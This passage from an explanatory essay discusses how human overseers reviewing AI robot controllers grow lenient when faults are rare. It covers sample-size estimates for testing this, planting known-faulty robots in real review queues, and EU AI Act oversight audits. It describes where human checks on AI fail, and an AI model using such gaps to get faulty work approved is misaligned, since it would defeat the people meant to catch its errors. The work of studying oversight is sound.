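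In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the shift was also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Overseers of real controllers seldom get such prompt feedback, so the experimenter shouldn't give it either once the practice robots are done.

The experimenter could test the effect of rarity directly by having some people review batches in which 5 per cent of the robots are faulty, but this would take a lot of reviewing time. If each person reviewed 100 robots, 5 of them faulty, each group would need about 35 people even without allowing for differences between robots. At five minutes per robot, each group would spend roughly 290 hours reviewing.

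Higher rewards might partly offset the effect. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal, but rarity influenced them more than reward did. Overseers might therefore become lenient even if a company paid them bonuses for catching faulty robots.

### Tests in real review work

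A company could run a version of the experiment on its own overseers by adding robots with known faults to their normal queue. Otherwise it learns about a wrongful approval only when a robot fails, and may miss faults that haven't yet caused an accident. The overseers should know that some robots are tests, but not which ones, and software must stop the test robots from going into use. The company could include rule explanations in a random half of the files.

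*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares tests like this with checklists as ways to assess compliance with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. An auditor can easily confirm with a checklist that overseers know about their tendency to trust AI too much, but this doesn't establish whether they catch errors. Tests do establish this, but they take expertise and money, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat the tests as its systems and staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, using tests where a checklist gives no clear answer.

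Planting faulty robots also changes the work that the test is supposed to measure. If a company reviews 1,000 robots a year and 10 of them are faulty, planting 40 more faulty ones raises the faulty share from 1 per cent to almost 5 per cent. Overseers who meet more faulty robots will probably become stricter, so the test would underestimate the share of faulty robots they normally approve.

Planting faults can measure wrongful approval but may not do much to reduce it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra cases with known cancers did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. A company that wanted fewer wrongful approvals might do just as well by having a second person review each robot, although the cockpit experiments with two-person crews suggest that this can fail too.

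One company's results would also be too imprecise to settle whether rules increase wrongful approvals. With 20 planted robots that come with rules and 20 that don't, each judged once, the company could reliably detect only a difference of about 44 percentage points or more in wrongful approvals. To detect a difference of 20 percentage points, several companies would have to use the same kinds of planted faults and pool their results.
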